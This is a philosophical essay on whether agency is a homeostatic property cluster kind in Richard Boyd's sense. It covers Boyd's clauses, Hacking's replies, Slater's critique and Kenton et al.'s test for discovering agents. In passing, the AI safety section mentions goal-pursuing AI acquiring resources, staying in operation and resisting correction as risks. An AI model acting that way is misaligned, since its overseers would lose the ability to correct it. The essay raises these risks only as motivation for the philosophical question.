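# Agency as a homeostatic property cluster kind

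## What are the options between an exact definition of agency and a mere way of speaking?

Agency is whatever makes a system an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals. Biologists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers all rely on the idea, but they disagree about what unites the things it covers. Some want an exact definition, while others think that calling a system an agent is only a useful way to describe it. The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds suggests an option between these two. Agency might be a homeostatic property cluster kind, which is roughly a set of properties that tend to occur together for causal reasons, with no sharp boundary.

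People have at one time or another used the word "agent" for a thermostat, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, a dog, a company, and an AI system that completes a day's worth of software work. The word adds hardly anything for the thermostat, since someone who knows the set temperature and the wiring already knows what it will do. It adds a good deal for the dog, because it helps us predict what the dog will do without knowing anything about canine neurons. If the dog wants to get into the kitchen and someone shuts the door, we expect it to scratch, whine or go round through the garden. Similarly, a company whose supplier raises prices will probably look for another supplier. The bacterium is somewhere between the dog and the thermostat. If someone moves the sugar, the bacterium will drift after it, but it can do little more than swim straight and tumble.

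AI systems are the newest case, and an odd one. A common measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracking page by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task at which a system succeeds with a given reliability, say half the time, with length counted in the hours a human expert would need. But a system can keep working on a task without completing it. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, describes leaving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a new variant of the programming language Python, free to organise the work and start sub-agents. After thirty-five hours and about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), it had produced a lot of code but nothing of value. Calling that system an agent would have been a reason to expect it to keep working, but not to expect it to succeed.

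Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach an outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of it, which has two parts. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that internal corrections keep it on course when something pushes it off. Nagel's example is the water in human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. But a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and Nagel had to add a further condition to exclude marbles. So even very simple systems can be goal-directed in the barest sense. Agency seems to require more, but what more it requires is disputed.

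### A line to find, or a line to draw

An exact definition is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions that settles every case. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Discovering Agents*: agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it starts going left. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The definition is attractive because we can apply it by changing the world and watching how the system responds, without looking into its mind or trusting an intuition.

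By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if the heater were altered to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but in general not the resulting policy, which is frozen after training. An AI system that reads an error message and changes its plan would seem to pass the test, at least for changes it can notice, even though its trained parameters stay fixed. Other exact definitions draw the line elsewhere. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires goals, a persistent memory, an interface to an environment and a component that generates policies, and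 is deliberately restrictive. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) ranks information processing in three classes and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest.

The rival view is that agency is stance-relative: a system is an agent only relative to an observer's choice to describe it as one, an idea that owes much to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions, which are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. It argues that checking any of the four first requires a choice. For example, someone has to decide whether a person wielding a stick ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Goals require a choice too, because a broken thermostat that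 always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such goals as meaningless takes more than the behaviour alone. The paper also points out that even the test with the mouse depends on which variables the modeller puts into the causal model.

They do not conclude that all choices of frame are equally good. They suggest that one might prefer the frames that predict and explain best, but leave open which principle to use. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that this view makes agency a property of the perspective and no longer of the system, which is a fair description of the view but not yet an argument against it.

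### Natural kinds and projectibility

The philosophy of natural kinds gives good reasons to doubt that agency must either have an exact boundary or depend on us for its existence.

A natural kind is a category that supports induction and explanation because it matches causes in the world. Copper is a natural kind. Pure samples all melt at about 1,085 degrees Celsius, so after melting a few, one can be confident about the next. Things that weigh less than a kilogram are not a natural kind. An apple and a spoonful of mercury both belong to that category, but learning that the apple is edible gives no reason to think the mercury is. Philosophers call a category projectible when one can reasonably expect what holds for its observed members to hold for unobserved ones. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, ties this to particular inferences: a category P is projectible relative to a property Q if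 one can legitimately infer from "x is P" to "x is Q". Copper is projectible relative to its melting point, but not relative to who owns it. Trivial inferences do not count, such as inferring that something weighs under two kilograms because it weighs under one.

The word "natural" can mislead here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that it describes the grouping, not the things in the group, so elements that exist only because physicists made them in a laboratory can qualify. A thermostat or an AI system is therefore not ruled out just because somebody built it.

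A clear definition is not enough to make a category projectible. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same evidence appears to support both the prediction that an emerald first dug up after that date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

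Everyone predicts green rather than grue (green if examined before a certain date, blue if not). But grue is no vaguer than green and blue, so an unclear definition can't be the problem. Nor can the problem be that grue is defined using two colours and a date. If "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green if not, then, as *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, one can define green in the same way using grue and bleen. Khalidi suspects that the puzzle in its deepest form may have no satisfactory answer, and thinks it more tractable to ask what makes the properties we do know cluster together. An exact definition of "agent" could likewise settle every case and still be as useless for prediction as grue.

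### Sharpness, objectivity and induction

Whether a category has a sharp boundary, whether it is objective, and whether it supports induction are different questions. A category is objective if membership depends on the things themselves and not on a choice by whoever sorts them. People arguing about agency often infer that it isn't objective because it has no sharp boundary, and then that it is no use to science because it isn't objective. Neither inference holds in general.

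The category of things that weigh under a kilogram is exact and objective, since scales give the same result whoever reads them, but it supports almost no induction.

Biological species often lack sharp boundaries, but they still support induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) includes, among the criteria that philosophers have suggested for natural kinds, the absence of any smooth transition from one kind to another. Chemical elements meet this criterion, since chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom lies between them. Species often do not, because when a population slowly splits in two, there may be no generation at which one species became two. Still, ducks have webbed feet, and we can expect the next duck to have them too. According to the encyclopedia's account, kinds with vague boundaries can be robust enough for induction if something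 causes their properties to occur together. Okasha makes a related point about goals in animals, that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side.

Cuts of beef show that a category can support induction even if its boundaries are not objective. American and British butchers divide the same animal along different lines, and Khalidi prints the two charts side by side to illustrate the view that our categories reflect our interests. Butchers decide where the brisket ends, but a cook who has bought a few briskets still knows that the next one will be tough and will need hours in the oven, because the muscle was there before the butcher chose where to cut. Khalidi is also wary of inferring that groups are not real from the fact that people sort things according to their interests, because one of those interests is finding out which groups there are.

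A middle position is that agency is a group of properties that causes in the world keep together, so finding some of them in a system is a reason to expect the others. On this view agency has no sharp boundary, and a thermostat can always remain a borderline case without giving us any reason to doubt that a dog is an agent.

This position is coherent, but it may not be true of agency. It holds for ducks and briskets because those categories support successful predictions, and the category of agency would have to do the same.

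### Are we confused about agency?

This matters in practice to AI safety researchers. Kenton and colleagues want a way to discover agents because an AI system that competently pursues a goal might be dangerous. The pursuit can go wrong in circumstances its designers did not anticipate, and acquiring resources and staying in operation help achieve many goals.

Some researchers go further and hold that people must understand agency before they can make powerful systems reliable. "We are confused about agency" is a common phrase in agent foundations, a line of mathematical research that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People usually use it to argue for delaying AI development until that research is further along. The forum post *We are confused about agency* argues that the phrase misdescribes what we know, though its writer is only about 65 per cent confident of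 this.

The writer's main argument is an analogy with life. Biologists have general principles such as natural selection. They also know of features that most organisms share, such as genetic information in DNA, and of thermodynamic limits that apply to all organisms. The mechanisms they find vary greatly, and some are far more puzzling than others, but that doesn't mean biologists are confused about life. Agency may similarly be more intricate than confusing, with decision theory, economics and learning theory each describing part of it in overlapping terms. If so, it is a mistake to wait for a single definition.

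One critic answered that anomalies in the standard theory of ideal agents are clues to a better theory. The standard theory says that an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The critic compared this to physics before Einstein, when physicists had plenty of working equations about space and time but would have been wrong to take comfort in them. The writer replied that physics is a poor guide here because real agents have limited time and memory, and there is no prior reason to expect an elegant theory of such bounded agents. The critic agreed that this was close to the crux of their disagreement.

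Another critic accepted the comparison with life, at least for the sake of argument, but used it to support the opposite conclusion. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, the systems through which genes switch one another on and off, and so lacked a fundamental concept without any way of noticing. This seems the better of the two replies because it does not require agency to have a tidy theory, only some central mechanisms that nobody has found yet. Anyone who thinks that causes hold the properties of agents together should be interested in those mechanisms too.

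A third participant wanted to understand artificial agents as clearly as a nuclear engineer understands a power plant. The engineer can calculate the plant's energy output and radiation in advance and prepare for the ways it might fail.

Someone eventually asked for a definition and supplied about twenty test cases. The respondent said that agents are "an empirical cluster" of systems that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets, and that there is probably no natural sharp definition. The respondent still classified particular cases, counting a dog, an ant swarm and Amazon (the company) as agents, a thermostat as a very weak agent or none, and evolution by natural selection as not an agent. It is sometimes useful to describe the United Kingdom as an agent, but probably not the membrane of a bacterium.

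The obvious objection was that giving up formal rigour is a serious loss for AI safety. The reply was that the loss is serious only for safety plans that rely on a precise definition. That is fair, but even a sensible list of verdicts does not explain why learning, planning and steering occur in the same systems.

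## What is a homeostatic property cluster kind?

A homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind is a natural kind that consists of a cluster of properties and the causes that keep them together. In physiology, homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature or the water in its blood steady. Boyd uses the word more broadly, for any causal process that tends to keep the properties of a cluster together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives human height as an example. Hardly anyone is taller than 2.5 metres. Children inherit their build from their parents, and the pituitary fault that can make someone a giant also causes serious illness and often an early death, so giants are less likely to have children.

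### Locke and the yellow flame

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the problem behind his theory to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke accepted that nature makes things alike, but he thought that people sort them into kinds. He called the list of ideas we attach to the name of a kind of substance its nominal essence. For gold, the list might include yellow, heavy and malleable. A different list would mark out a kind just as well, as long as nature can combine the qualities on it.

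But Locke also thought that the qualities we observe depend on the structure of parts too small to see. Suppose every sample of gold so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of its hidden structure. We can expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. If people chose the list of qualities that defines "gold" arbitrarily, we have no such reason. Boyd points out that settling for guesswork instead of knowledge doesn't help, because we would have no reason to guess one way rather than the other. Locke seems to have seen the difficulty, since in places he recommends that people with experience of natural bodies include in each definition the qualities they find constantly together.

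Boyd argues that induction works when our categories fit the causes that make our generalisations true, a fit he calls accommodation. His example, in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), is the colour that sodium salts give to a flame. Table salt turns a burner flame yellow, and so does washing soda. After a few such trials, a chemist can reasonably expect yellow from an untested sodium salt, because the category "sodium salt" picks out the cause of the colour. Heat lifts the outermost electron of a sodium atom to a higher energy, and the atom gives off yellow light when the electron drops back. The category "white powder" groups table salt with sugar and chalk, so a chemist who tested some white powders could not predict what the next one would do.

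Fitting categories to causes takes some knowledge of causes. The chemist already has reasons to think that the metal in the salt matters and that the day of the week doesn't. Boyd argues that every judgement about which generalisations deserve testing depends in this way on earlier theories, which new evidence can overturn. Empiricists, who distrust claims about unobservable structures, can accept this by treating the earlier theories as a record of which inductions have worked before. Boyd also infers that the theories must be roughly true about things nobody can observe, but his case for a broader theory of natural kinds uses only the part that both sides accept.

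So the more people use a category for induction and explanation, the more its definition should depend on what the world is like. Boyd points out that biologists have had to find out what a gene is, while people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like. Being legally married in New York State is a mixture of the two cases. Its legal definition involves consent, a psychological notion that explains a lot, but also such matters as whether the person who performed the ceremony was properly ordained. "Agent" is probably a mixture too, at least if one includes its legal sense of someone authorised to act for another.

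### Why not a hidden essence?

By the 1970s philosophers had a well-known alternative to Locke's lists. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H2O, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built an account of natural kinds on cases like this. Kripke argued that a metal that looked just like gold but did not have atomic number 79 would not be gold, and that if we found animals that looked like tigers but were reptiles, we would deny that they were tigers. Many readers concluded from such examples that every natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that explains their other properties.

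According to the encyclopedia's account, the philosopher Nathan Salmon showed that "water is H2O" implies that water has an essence only if we add the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Anyone who grants that premise has already granted that substances have essences. The premise may well be true of water, but it gives no reason to expect that dogs or agents have essences too.

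Boyd kept this account's claims that we find out by investigation what defines a kind, and that a word can refer to a kind through a causal connection, even if nobody who uses the word knows the right definition. He rejected the demand for necessary and sufficient conditions.

Boyd's argument starts from gold, a kind that does have a defining property. Gold is a useful category because many properties go with atomic number 79, including a melting point, a density and a resistance to rust. Boyd observes that even gold is a natural kind because of the whole family of correlated properties, and that the defining property is just one we have singled out. We could instead take the whole family as the definition, and then ask whether there are kinds where the correlations are imperfect, so that most members have most of the properties but no property belongs to them all. Boyd thought there are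 many, including biological species, which philosophers had always treated as typical natural kinds.

### Hacking's challenge

The 1991 paper was a reply to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that realists were too enthusiastic about natural kinds and applied the idea to almost everything. As Boyd understood him, Hacking held that things in a fuzzy category are grouped by family resemblances, and that people rather than nature decide what belongs.

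"Family resemblance" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase. His main example was games. Chess, patience, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall are all games, but there seems to be no feature that they all share, only a network of overlapping similarities. According to *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015), Wittgenstein intended the idea to counter his own earlier attempts to define the essence of terms like "proposition" and "language".

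Boyd agreed that people might hold some clusters together by convention, but he claimed that in a great many others the unity is "causal rather than conceptual". The properties of a species, for example, go together because of how animals breed and develop, and they would do so even if nobody had a word for the species.

In *On Boyd*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Hacking (1991) called the cluster theory the best recent contribution to the subject and thought it would have pleased Bertrand Russell, who had compared natural kinds to neighbourhoods in topology. He complained that Boyd had quoted him out of context. The sentence about people deciding who is in the family stated a thesis that Hacking had attributed, "a little maliciously", to the linguist George Lakoff. Hacking himself had only conjectured that a great many family resemblance words rely on social factors. He also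 denied that he, or the tradition he was describing, had ever required necessary and sufficient conditions, and he dated that tradition to the early nineteenth century rather than to Locke.

Hacking thought it was a mistake to treat "property cluster" and "family resemblance" as two names for one idea, because Wittgenstein had introduced family resemblance words as a contrast to words like the names of species. Hacking and Boyd did not disagree about whether a natural kind can have fuzzy edges.

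"Agent" could be a word like "game" or a word like "dog". Both have unclear edges, and neither seems to have a definition that covers every case. However, we can learn much more about one dog from other dogs than about one game from other games. If a few dogs became ill after eating chocolate, we know to keep it away from the next dog, but we learn very little about a child playing with a ball from knowing that chess has rules and a winner. If agency is only a family resemblance, as with games, a person who knows all about dogs and companies shouldn't expect to know much about a new kind of agent.

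Hacking and Boyd did disagree about categories of people. Hacking thought that when experts classify people, the people often change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Boyd agreed that this happens but replied that classifications change the world only through ordinary causes. Calling people unemployed may affect how they behave, but only because someone reads a form or loses a benefit. A theorist's adoption of a category doesn't by itself create any fact about them. Hacking questioned why this mattered, since the classification "fish fork" also affects the makers of expensive silverware through ordinary causes, and Boyd thought that classification was purely conventional.

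Hacking is right that the principle doesn't establish very much. It rules out the idea that theorists create the facts by describing them, but a category that changes whenever someone studies it could still be useless for prediction. Boyd's better argument was that this usually doesn't happen. He doubted that the effects of studying a category could undermine, for example, every generalisation about how unemployment affects wages. Hacking did not accept the wider project, and in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007) he judged that the whole tradition of natural kinds was in disarray.

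### The eleven clauses, and dogs

Boyd's fullest statement of the theory, in the 1999 essay, has eleven clauses, and the first two contain its core. Manolo Martínez, in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters*, notes that Boyd probably intended some of the other nine as further necessary conditions, which suggests that it isn't obvious which ones. Dogs are a convenient example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* uses them to explain the theory.

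Clause 1 requires a family of properties that occur together in many cases, and do so contingently, meaning that logic alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, dogs tend to have four legs, two eyes, fur, a keen nose and a pregnancy of about nine weeks. If we know that Lizzy is a dog, we can predict that she has four legs and do much better than chance. By contrast, all bachelors are unmarried men simply because that is what the word means.

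Clause 2 is about causal maintenance. Either some of the properties favour the presence of the others, or underlying processes keep them all present, or both. In dogs it is both. Teeth that cut meat are of little use without a gut that can digest it, so each favours the other. There are also at least four processes that keep dogs similar:

- Dogs interbreed, which spreads genes through the population.
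- They share ancestors, from whom they inherited most of their genes in the first place.
- They share a course of development, so that similar genes in similar wombs produce similar puppies.
- They face common selection, from their surroundings and from human breeders.

Ruth Millikan's *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* describes how interbreeding also combines each gene with different genes in every generation. A gene can therefore last only if it works with many different combinations of the genes already in the pool. A mutation that helped one unusual dog but harmed most others would soon disappear, which tends to keep dogs alike even though nothing monitors their similarity.

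Clauses 3 and 9 require causal importance. The properties and processes must together have effects that matter in theory or in practice, and matter enough to make the category a natural kind in Boyd's sense, one that helps to fit our inferences to causes. Vets rely on dogs being such a kind when they give a puppy a vaccine that was tested on other dogs. A stable cluster can fail this requirement. If the coins in one man's pocket were always old, scratched and Belgian because he never emptied it, the cluster would have a cause, but we could learn hardly anything from it.

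Clauses 4 and 5 cover the kind's name and its definition. People apply the name to things with most of the properties in the cluster. The properties and mechanisms themselves define the kind, and investigators have to find out which ones belong in the definition. They can't do this by analyzing what the name means. A child's definition of a dog might begin with barking, but a biologist would give more weight to interbreeding, because the exchange of genes sustains so many of the other properties.

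Clauses 6 and 7 deal with imperfect cases, in which a thing has only some of the properties or only some of the mechanisms are at work in it. A dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. So is a neutered dog, which will never exchange genes with other dogs but has the same ancestry and development as they do. In harder cases, the relative weight of the different properties is a question for theory, and our intuitions about the word "dog" won't settle it.

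Sometimes theory won't settle the question either, and clause 8 allows for this. Some things will have only some of the properties, and even a person who knew every relevant fact and every true theory would have no more reason to include them in the kind than to exclude them. Dingoes may be an example. They descend from dogs that people took to Australia thousands of years ago, and they still interbreed with domestic dogs. But they have lived wild for most of that time, and they usually breed once a year, while most domestic dogs can breed twice. Some zoologists class them as dogs and others as a separate species. More research may settle the matter, but the zoologists might already agree on all the relevant facts, with nothing further to discover.

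The animals that lived while wolves were turning into dogs are a clearer case, since presumably no wolf ever gave birth to a dog. Boyd, like Darwin, regards such populations as a consequence of evolutionary theory.

Under clause 11, a kind can remain the same kind while its cluster gains and loses properties and its mechanisms change. Boyd compares it to a historical object. English has changed a great deal since Chaucer, but there was no day when one language replaced another. The typical dog of today also differs from the typical dog of ten thousand years ago, and breeders have influenced dogs much more in the last two centuries than before. The conditions for being a dog can therefore differ between periods or places.

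Species also show why a hidden essence is hard to find in biology. An essential trait of dogs would have to occur in every dog that ever lives and in nothing else in the history of life. A mutation could remove the trait from a single puppy. Other species could share it, because related species inherit the same genes from common ancestors and unrelated ones evolve similar traits under similar pressures, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs. The encyclopedia's *Species* considers such an essential trait possible but unlikely.

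The same entry raises two objections to Boyd. The first is that his theory explains why members of a species are alike but neglects their lasting differences, such as those between males and females, or between a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. This seems repairable, because the cluster could include the fact that the animals come in two sexes or pass through certain stages. Ingo Brigandt, in *Natural kinds and concepts*, argues that variation can be part of what makes a kind the kind it is, since a species without variation couldn't evolve.

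The objection from ancestry is more serious. Most biologists who classify organisms treat a species as a single branch of the tree of life. For them, an animal exactly like a dog that evolved separately on another planet would not be a dog. Boyd counts shared ancestry among the mechanisms, but his theory ultimately decides membership by similarity. If the biologists are right, species, his favourite example, fit the theory less well than he thought.

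This matters less for agency than for dogs. A dog, a company and an AI system do not belong to one family tree, so agency could not be a kind the way a lineage is. Millikan, who thinks of species as historical kinds, agrees with Boyd that there may be many other HPC kinds whose members are similar because of causes that can operate anywhere and at any time. Agency would have to be mostly of that type. Anyone who argues that agency is an HPC kind therefore can't simply point to species, and must identify causes that keep agents similar to one another, as interbreeding does for dogs.

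### Clause 10 and the search for a sharper term

The remaining clause, clause 10, bears directly on exact definitions of agency. It is the claim that if we replaced the term for an HPC kind with a significantly less vague one, the new term would no longer refer to a natural kind. Boyd thinks any such replacement would force us either to treat as important a distinction that is irrelevant to explanation or induction, or to ignore a similarity that is relevant to them.

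Evolution depends on inherited variation and intermediate populations, so Boyd argues that a classification of species that removed them by decree would hide what evolutionary theory is about. Suppose a committee defined the first dog as the first animal in the wolf lineage to carry a particular gene. This would settle every case, but the first carrier would have been nearly identical to its littermates, and the boundary would separate animals that behaved and bred in the same way. A biologist who took the boundary seriously would look for a sudden change from wolf to dog that never happened.

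If agency is an HPC kind, a better definition will not remove its vagueness. For example, Kenton and colleagues propose a test that counts the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. If a frozen policy and a policy that still learns pursue their goals with equal persistence and cause the same trouble when someone tries to stop them, this test separates things that we have reason to study together, even if the difference between them is deep.

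Clause 10 is easy to abuse, however. It has to be shown to be true of the particular kind in question, and calling a muddled concept an HPC kind is not enough to count its muddles in its favour. In 1800, for example, a chemist could reasonably have described gold as a cluster of properties, namely a yellow colour, great density, softness and resistance to most acids. Atomic number later gave gold an exact boundary, and the category became better at supporting predictions. As the encyclopedia's *Natural Kinds* explains, this is because the laws of physics rule out fractional nuclear charges, so there are no in-between atoms for a sharp definition to misclassify.

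We can't tell from a word's vagueness whether it will turn out to be like "gold" in 1800 or like "dog". To find out, someone has to propose a sharper term and compare how well it and the original support predictions. So people who think agency is a cluster should welcome exact definitions as things to test. If one predicted the behaviour of new systems better than the loose concept does, that would be evidence that clause 10 doesn't hold for agency.

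An exact definition can also be useful without capturing a natural kind. A town that licenses dogs needs a rule about dingoes, and an engineer testing a thousand AI systems needs a criterion that a computer can apply. Clause 10 is no reason for them to stop using such definitions, but it is a reason not to conclude that they have discovered what a dog or an agent is.

### Natural for which purposes?

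Boyd thinks a category is natural only relative to what he calls a disciplinary matrix, a phrase he takes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He uses it to mean a family of inferential practices that share a set of concepts, whether or not the family matches a university department. A kind is natural relative to a matrix if having a term for it helps to fit the inferences people make within the matrix to the relevant causes.

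For example, mineralogists discovered in the nineteenth century that the name "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who measures the density of one piece of jade can't safely assume the same figure for the next, so in mineralogy jade is not a natural kind. But both minerals are unusually tough, so a carver who learns from one how thin a handle can be without snapping has learned something about the other. Jade is therefore a better candidate for a natural kind relative to the carver's inferences.

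Boyd argues that naturalness can depend on what people are trying to infer without giving up realism, the view that our categories can match divisions that exist whatever we think. People choose the questions, but they don't thereby choose which categories will help to answer them. For example, the carvers' interest in toughness did not make jade tough. Boyd also relies here on the principle he defended against Hacking, that adopting a scheme of classification adds to the causal powers of the things classified only through ordinary causes.

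According to the encyclopedia's *Natural Kinds*, Anjan Chakravartty argues that as realists have become more liberal about what counts as a natural kind, their accounts have collapsed into conventionalism, the view that our kinds are our own invention. Carl Craver has raised a related worry about the conventions involved in deciding which mechanisms count as the same. Boyd's theory does allow many more natural kinds than the old picture did, including some that matter only to small groups of people, but it still excludes most categories. No profession could improve its predictions by adopting "grue", or by grouping things according to whether they weigh less than a kilogram and belong to somebody called Martin. That seems realist enough, although the theory doesn't provide a single list of the world's kinds.

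The question of whether agency is a natural kind is incomplete until someone specifies which inferences the category should support. An economist who predicts how firms respond to a tax, a biologist who studies how bacteria find food, and a safety researcher who wants to know whether an AI system will resist correction make different inferences. One category might serve all three, or the word "agent" might be as misleading across these fields as "jade" is in mineralogy, where it covers two different minerals.

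### Two notions of definition

People can also talk past each other because they want different things from a definition. Boyd distinguishes two types of definition. A programmatic definition states the role a kind plays in a field's explanations and inductions. An explanatory definition states the properties and mechanisms that enable the kind to play that role.

The gene illustrates the difference between programmatic and explanatory definitions. Early in the twentieth century, a geneticist could have defined a gene as whatever parents pass to their offspring that accounts for patterns of inheritance. This programmatic definition did not specify what genes are made of, but it was good enough to guide decades of breeding experiments. The explanatory definition came later and refers to stretches of DNA and what cells do with them, but it did not show that the earlier geneticists were wrong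 about what they meant by "gene".

A programmatic definition can turn out to describe nothing real. Eighteenth-century chemists gave phlogiston a clear definition by its role, as the substance that burning things release, but no substance has that role.

A programmatic definition of agency might be "whatever allows us to predict what a system will do from the outcome it pursues, without knowing how it works inside". People could accept this definition while disagreeing about whether agents need a persistent memory or need only adapt to the effects of their actions. They would be offering rival explanatory definitions of the same thing, and evidence could help to decide between them. Someone who says that agents are just the systems we find it useful to describe as having goals has given roughly the programmatic definition and declined to look for an explanatory one. That would be the right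 attitude if agency, like phlogiston, had no explanatory definition to find, but it would be premature if agency had one, as the gene did.

### A checklist

The eleven clauses are too many to apply one by one to a new category, and several describe how the term behaves once the main conditions are met. To establish that a category is an HPC kind, one needs to show six things.

1. Co-occurrence: the properties occur together far more often than chance in a stated range of cases. It must be possible to check for each property separately, because otherwise the definition alone might guarantee that they go together.
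2. Causal maintenance: some process keeps the properties together, or some of them favour the others. It is not enough that observers chose to look only at cases that have them all.
3. Inductive use: finding some of the properties in a new case makes successful predictions about the others, or about further effects, more likely. Whoever makes the claim should name the field or practice whose inferences the category improves.
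4. Imperfect cases that make sense: where a mechanism is weak or missing, the properties that it sustains tend to come apart.
5. No better sharp term: an exact replacement would separate cases that behave alike or lump together cases that don't. If a sharp term does at least as well, the category may still be a natural kind, but it is more like gold than like dogs.
6. Continuity: if the properties or mechanisms differ between times or places, there is a causal reason to count them as versions of one cluster and not as several clusters that share a name.

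## Does such a kind need a mechanism?

Philosophers who agree that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties disagree about whether anything has to hold the cluster together. Boyd thought that causes must do this. Others think the properties only need to occur together reliably, even if there is no reason why they do. This matters a lot for agency, because it would be much easier to show that planning, memory and persistence usually occur in the same systems than to find out why.

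The usual argument for requiring a cause is that a pattern might be due to luck. Suppose a roulette wheel has landed on red fifty times in a row. If we know the wheel is fair, we have no reason to expect red on the next spin, even if red does come up another fifty times. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke invented this case, and Slater (2015) uses it in *Natural Kindness* to introduce the view he opposes, that a kind can support induction only if something in nature binds its properties together.

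### A thermostat in the guest room

Slater first argues that a homeostatic mechanism isn't sufficient. His guest room has its own thermostat, a clear example of such a mechanism, but it keeps the temperature steady only while it has power and doesn't short out. Slater imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but then something has to keep the robot working, and a second robot would have the same problem. His guests therefore can't infer from the existence of a thermostat that the room will stay warm.

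Slater also raises a problem, taken from Carl Craver, about what counts as the same mechanism. The cells in Slater's liver are like the cells in his wife's liver, but the processes that maintain them go on in two different bodies. So if liver cells form one kind because of a shared mechanism, it must be a shared *kind* of mechanism. But then what makes mechanisms belong to one kind? If the answer is that a further kind of mechanism maintains their properties, the same question arises about that kind. Slater grants that this regress might end in some cases, but he can't think of a clear example.

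Slater also argues that a mechanism isn't necessary. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look so similar that biologists at first thought they were physically identical. They don't interbreed, so gene exchange can't be keeping them alike. He thinks they are alike because they had a common ancestor and not much has happened since to make them differ. He borrows Francis Crick's phrase "frozen accidents" for such cases.

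Sometimes the causes acting on a kind even divide it. Suppose that in a bird species, individuals with small or large beaks survive better than those with medium ones. Over many generations the species may split in two. But a conservationist with a ten-year plan can still rely on what she knows about the birds, because ten years is too short for the split to matter.

An obvious objection is that inheritance is a causal process, and it keeps the flies alike and the birds alike. Slater finds it ad hoc to count inheritance as a mechanism, because it also allows the variation that evolution depends on. We would be counting it when a species stays the same and ignoring it when the species changes. This reply is not very convincing, because inheritance can explain why members of a species are alike even if it sometimes lets differences through, just as a photocopier that smudges one page in a hundred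 still explains why the copies look like the original.

Slater has a better case against mechanisms understood as machinery with interacting parts. But Boyd's definition was never that narrow, though de Canson notes in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that most of the literature treats it as if it were. Slater says he might admit to reading the word "mechanism" too literally if Boyd's defenders said more about what a homeostatic mechanism is. He is right to ask, because if every cause counts as a mechanism, the claim that agency has one rules out very little.

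### Five friends at the mall

Slater proposes dropping the mechanism and keeping the stability it was supposed to provide. A cluster is stable in his sense when some of its properties reliably indicate the rest. The members of the kind need not keep their properties for long. A radium atom may decay at any moment and stop being radium, but chemists can still learn a great deal about radium.

His example is a group of five friends, Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there as well. They may all leave in five minutes, but wherever a few of them are, you can expect the others. Slater calls this cliquish stability. Let F be a cluster of properties and let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be smaller groups of properties from it. F is cliquishly stable if, for anything x and for many of these smaller groups,

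□[(F₁x ⇒ Fx) ∧ (F₂x ⇒ Fx) ∧ (F₃x ⇒ Fx) ∧ …]

The arrow means "makes it probable that", and Fx means that x has many, but not necessarily all, of the properties in F. The box means that these connections would still hold if circumstances were different. Slater excludes suppositions that contradict the laws of nature or the connections themselves, and those that are irrelevant to the field in question.

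An example he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange shows why relevance matters. Anthropologists believe that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A, because nobody in the small group that crossed from Siberia happened to carry the gene variant for type B. This pattern began as an accident, and a milder winter twelve thousand years ago might have prevented it. But an emergency doctor can rely on it, because nothing she might do differently for her patient would change it.

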